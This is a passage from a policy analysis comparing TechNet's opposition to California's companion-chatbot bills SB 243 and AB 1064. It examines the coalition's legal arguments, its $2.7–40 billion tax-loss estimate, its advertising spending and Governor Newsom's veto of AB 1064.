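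It is unclear whether TechNet still opposed SB 1119 by the time it passed. OpenAI, a TechNet member, supported the law, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* on the day Newsom signed it.

### Whether defending SB 243 amounts to supporting it

TechNet could have written its 2026 letters without changing its mind about SB 243. In July 2025 it called the bill's right to sue "overly punitive", and six months later it asked the Senate to leave the law alone. Defeating SB 243 in 2025 would have left California without a companion chatbot law, whereas defeating SB 300 in 2026 would leave SB 243 in place. A group that preferred no law to SB 243, but preferred SB 243 to something stricter, would oppose the bill in the first year and defend the law in the second.

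The wording of the January letter supports this reading. "Consequential" means important, not necessarily good, and TechNet did not write that it had backed SB 243 or that the legislature was right to pass it. TechNet described the right to sue as "an already powerful enforcement mechanism" while warning about liability. Its offer to discuss "targeted, evidence-based adjustments" later would cover changes that loosen the law as well as changes that tighten it.

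TechNet accepted SB 243 in practice. It did not ask lawmakers to repeal the law in either letter, and in the second it described companies as busy building systems to comply. But it kept its main objection. In its letter on SB 1119, TechNet complained that the bill borrowed SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which "scopes in general-purpose AI systems". Its example was a productivity assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork.

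## TechNet's campaign against AB 1064 compared with its stance on SB 243

TechNet raised some of the same objections to AB 1064 as to SB 243. Its coalition was right that AB 1064 could cover ChatGPT. But the coalition based some of its arguments on drafts that Bauer-Kahan had already replaced. Its largest figure, a loss of up to $40 billion a year in state tax revenue, was based on the assumption that the bill would do far more than its text allowed.

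### What AB 1064 would have banned

The final text is in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. Operators could not have offered a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
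- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the user's beliefs or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
- pursuing engagement at the expense of the safeguards above.

AB 1064 borrowed its definition of a companion chatbot from New York's law. The system had to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by doing all three of these things: remembering past sessions to personalize the conversation, asking unsolicited "emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The bill excluded customer service bots, businesses' internal tools, and systems designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance. SB 243's definition is looser because it depends on what a chatbot is capable of doing. AB 1064 probably covered fewer products but regulated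 them much more strictly.

Under AB 1064, the attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation. A child who suffered actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, could have sued for actual and punitive damages. The bill had no equivalent of SB 243's $1,000 minimum, but punitive damages could have been much larger.

### How Bauer-Kahan narrowed the bill

Earlier versions of AB 1064 covered much more than chatbots. *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, an undated fact sheet from the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, describes an original plan with risk assessments, audits and an independent oversight board. Dropping these cut the projected cost from several million dollars to the low hundreds of thousands.

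The May 2025 version of AB 1064 regulated "covered products", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). These included companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy, create a harmful attachment or manipulate a child into harmful behavior. They also included AI systems that gave children social scores or, with some exceptions, processed their biometric data, assessed their emotions or scraped images of their faces. The bill barred developers from making covered products for children and restricted training those products on children's personal information.

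Industry groups objected that nobody could check training data item by item at that scale. In July, Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove two of the training provisions. The September 5 amendments removed the rest, along with whistleblower protections and the whole category of covered products, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). TechNet was still listed as an opponent when staff last verified the list on September 8. The final version passed the Senate 31–6 and the Assembly 60–8.

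### The letters TechNet co-signed

TechNet led the coalition letter against SB 243, but against AB 1064 it joined two letters that Aodhan Downey of CCIA signed on behalf of five organizations, so their wording may reflect CCIA's priorities more than TechNet's. CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025) went to the Senate Appropriations Committee on August 18. Its *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) went to Newsom on September 19.

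In August, AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot closely resembled SB 243's, and the coalition criticized the phrase "social needs" much as TechNet had in July. It cited a theory that counts affection and "behavioral confirmation" as social needs, and argued that a polite tech support bot might supply both. It asked for an exemption for customer service bots. The September amendments added the exemption and replaced the definition. The coalition thanked lawmakers for the changes but still told Newsom that the bill might cover "effectively all chatbots".

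The coalition overstated how many chatbots the bill would cover. Many assistants remember past chats and discuss personal matters, but the bill applied only to those that also asked unsolicited emotional questions. The coalition argued that a bot checking whether a user needed anything would qualify, because it was asking about a desire and a desire can be an emotion, which is a stretch. Its other example, a bot that prompts a child to journal about their mental state, is more convincing.

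The coalition had a stronger case that the bill covered general-purpose models. In the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), Assembly staff agreed that the definition "embraces general-purpose chatbots" that simulate relationships, and gave the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine had used as an example. Staff saw the coverage that the coalition objected to as part of the bill's purpose.

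The coalition also argued that AB 1064 would violate minors' First Amendment right to receive information, especially that of 16- and 17-year-olds, citing the Supreme Court's 2011 decision striking down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The comparison has some force, because AB 1064 would have restricted chatbots according to what they might say. But the September letter made the restriction look like a flat ban. It quoted the bill's rule against making a companion chatbot "available to a child" but omitted the "unless" clause that followed. It also said the rule applied to "developers", a term the final text no longer used.

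The coalition argued that because some children would foreseeably pose as adults, AB 1064 would force companies to check ages intrusively or withhold the product. In the final text, however, "foreseeably" applied to harmful conduct, and a child who got past a reasonable age check did not count as a child. The coalition would have had a better argument if it had cited the clause that did push companies to check ages. Until 2027 the bill protected only users whom the operator actually knew to be children, but after that the operator had to have "reasonably determined" that a user was not a child, which a company that knew nothing about the user's age could hardly have done. SB 243 contains no such rule.

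Staff noted that Bauer-Kahan had copied the clause from a 2024 California law on addictive feeds. Ten days before the veto request, a federal appeals court had declined to block that law's age-verification requirements, according to the Daily Journal.

The coalition made a more general complaint about lawsuits, warning that "any private right of action" would encourage lawyers to stretch the law and would discourage innovation. It did not mention that only children who had suffered actual harm, or their parents, could sue under the bill.

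### Whether the bill amounted to a ban for minors

In August, TechNet and its allies had warned that the definition could end up "effectively prohibiting minors from any use of AI tools". A CCIA-led coalition developed this argument in a later letter, which Assembly staff quoted without naming the other signatories. The coalition asked how a general-purpose model could comply without excluding everyone under 18. For example, a model might give ordinary weight-loss tips to a child with no indication that the child had an eating disorder. Or a seven-year-old might ask whether Santa is real, and a kind answer would put the child's beliefs ahead of the facts.

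A lawsuit over Santa would be silly, and the child would struggle to prove harm. But the attorney general could have sought $25,000 without proving any, and the bill had no exception for kind answers. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics went further, saying chatbots would have had to give factually accurate responses. Those critics misread the clause, since a chatbot can get a fact wrong without flattering anyone.

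The words "not foreseeably capable" were the bigger problem. OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it is hard to call a harmful reply unforeseeable. If Bauer-Kahan's test were applied literally, a general-purpose model that fit the definition might well have failed it.

Companies could have offered minors a version without memory or unsolicited emotional questions, which would have fallen outside the bill's definition, instead of shutting them out. Minors would have lost some personalization but kept the rest of the product. It is uncertain whether a company could reliably stop a model from asking such questions, or would try when it risked $25,000 penalties. The ban was a plausible result of the bill, but it depended on how companies responded.

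Bauer-Kahan denied targeting educational uses. Her office's California State Assembly page, *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, acknowledges that chatbots can support learning and says the bill is "not going after these learning benefits". She told Lima-Strong that chatbots released to children should be "safe by design". Common Sense Media also maintained that the bill left industry room to innovate.

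These replies explain what the bill's supporters wanted, but not how ChatGPT could meet the test. The main disagreement was over who should bear the risk when a company can't rule out harm. Bauer-Kahan would have kept the product from children until it was safe enough, whereas the coalition thought children would lose more from this than they would gain in protection.

### The $2.7 billion to $40 billion estimate

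Both letters warned that AB 1064 could cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue by the end of the decade. The coalition calculated this range by taking forecasts of how much AI will add to economic output, which run from about 1% to about 15%, and applying those percentages to California's annual tax revenue of roughly $266 billion.

The calculation assumes that California would lose essentially all of AI's economic gains. The coalition called this a worst case, in which the state had "effectively banned" most practical uses of AI or restricted them to a tiny group of users. But AB 1064 restricted one kind of chatbot for people under 18. Adults could still have used AI at work and at home, and the bill exempted tools that businesses use internally. If the bill had cost California 1% of AI's gains, an illustrative figure, the same method would give a loss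 of $27 million to $400 million.

The estimate also didn't change between August and September, although Bauer-Kahan had removed much of the bill in between.

In smaller scenarios, the coalition estimated that moving 2,000 AI jobs out of California would cost the state about $29 million in income tax and up to $15 million in capital gains tax each year, or $44 million in all. Moving 20,000 jobs would cost $440 million. The coalition gave no evidence that any company would move jobs because of the bill. Moving would not have helped a company comply, because AB 1064 protected children living in California wherever the chatbot's developers worked.

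The state's estimate was much lower than the coalition's. The Department of Justice expected enforcement to cost about $500,000 or less, and Senate staff added an unknown cost for court cases. These figures cover only government costs, so they don't rule out harm to the economy, but they show that little of the coalition's estimate came from state projections.

### TechNet's ads and lobbying

TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on more than a dozen digital ads against AB 1064, according to Lima-Strong. One warned that the bill would "slam the brakes" on innovation, and another said teachers would not "be equipped to prepare students for the future". The Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) reported that the ads also urged the public to tell Newsom to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 on more than 90 ads about California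 politics, including over two dozen against AB 1064.

TechNet's spending was therefore small, and it advertised against at least one bill besides AB 1064. TechNet's *AB 1018 will Harm Small Businesses, Deter Innovation and Undercut California’s Economy* announced a campaign against a bill on automated decision systems. No TechNet ads against SB 243 are known.

TechNet's lobbying total is weaker evidence of how the two campaigns differed, because it covers both chatbot bills and many others. The group reported nearly $200,000 in California lobbying for the first half of 2025, about the same as the Chamber of Progress and more than three times CCIA's $60,000. Third-quarter spending would be more useful, since lobbying on the final votes and vetoes probably peaked then, but no published figure for TechNet is known. Wu (2025), in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*, put tech companies'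 total spending on lobbying in Sacramento at $2.5 million or more for the first half of the year.

After the veto, Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign." Bauer-Kahan later said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the session's last week. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) called such figures hard to verify but found that Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in 2025 and Meta nearly $5 million, with big jumps in the second half of the year. Both companies listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on. Neither total isolates spending on AB 1064, and none of this was TechNet's own spending.

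Boykin praised the veto in a statement on October 13. TechNet said that AB 1064 threatened learning tools, "potentially life-saving medical treatments" and "crisis response interventions", but did not explain how. These claims fit the earlier version of the bill slightly better, because it restricted systems that assess children's emotions, but even that version made exceptions for medical and emergency care.

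Press coverage sometimes confused the two campaigns. StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* named Padilla as the vetoed bill's author and described a July letter in which a TechNet executive complained about annual reports. SB 243 included annual reports, so the letter is almost certainly the one TechNet wrote against Padilla's bill.

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
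| Scope | Objected that it covered general-purpose models | Objected that it might cover nearly all chatbots |
| Private lawsuits | Wanted only the attorney general to enforce it | Warned against any private right of action |
| Age verification | Objected, though the text did not require it | Objected; the text created pressure for it from 2027 |
| Practical ban for minors | No known objection | Argued that minors could lose access to AI tools |
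| Lost classroom tools | Said the definition might cover education software | Made this a theme of its ads and veto statement |
| Public tone | Agreed with the intent but had "concerns" | Called the restrictions "vague and unworkable" |
| Ads | None known | More than a dozen, costing roughly $10,000 |
| Veto request | A CCIA official expected one, but none is known | Co-signed one on September 19 |
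| Statement after Newsom's decision | None known | Commended the veto |

### Newsom's reason for the veto

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 hours after signing SB 243 (Newsday, 2025). He wrote that he strongly supported Bauer-Kahan's goal but that her restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely and that keeping it from them would not prepare them for a future where AI is everywhere.

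Lima-Strong noted that Newsom's veto message echoed criticism from TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress. This similarity doesn't show that lobbying caused the veto. The message covered only part of the groups' case and did not mention lost tax revenue, private lawsuits, age verification or the First Amendment. Newsom could also have reached his conclusion by reading the bill, whose wording made a ban at least plausible. He had heard from the other side as well, since Attorney General Rob Bonta backed AB 1064.

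Newsom also relied on the protections in SB 243 but overstated one of them. He wrote that it required operators to "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material" for minors. The law requires only reasonable measures against sexually explicit images, and only for users the operator knows are minors. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media understated the law's protections when he told StateScoop that SB 243 did nothing to stop chatbots from promoting self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or illegal activities. The law requires a protocol for suicide and self-harm, but Weiss was right that it has no comparable rule for disordered eating or illegal activities.
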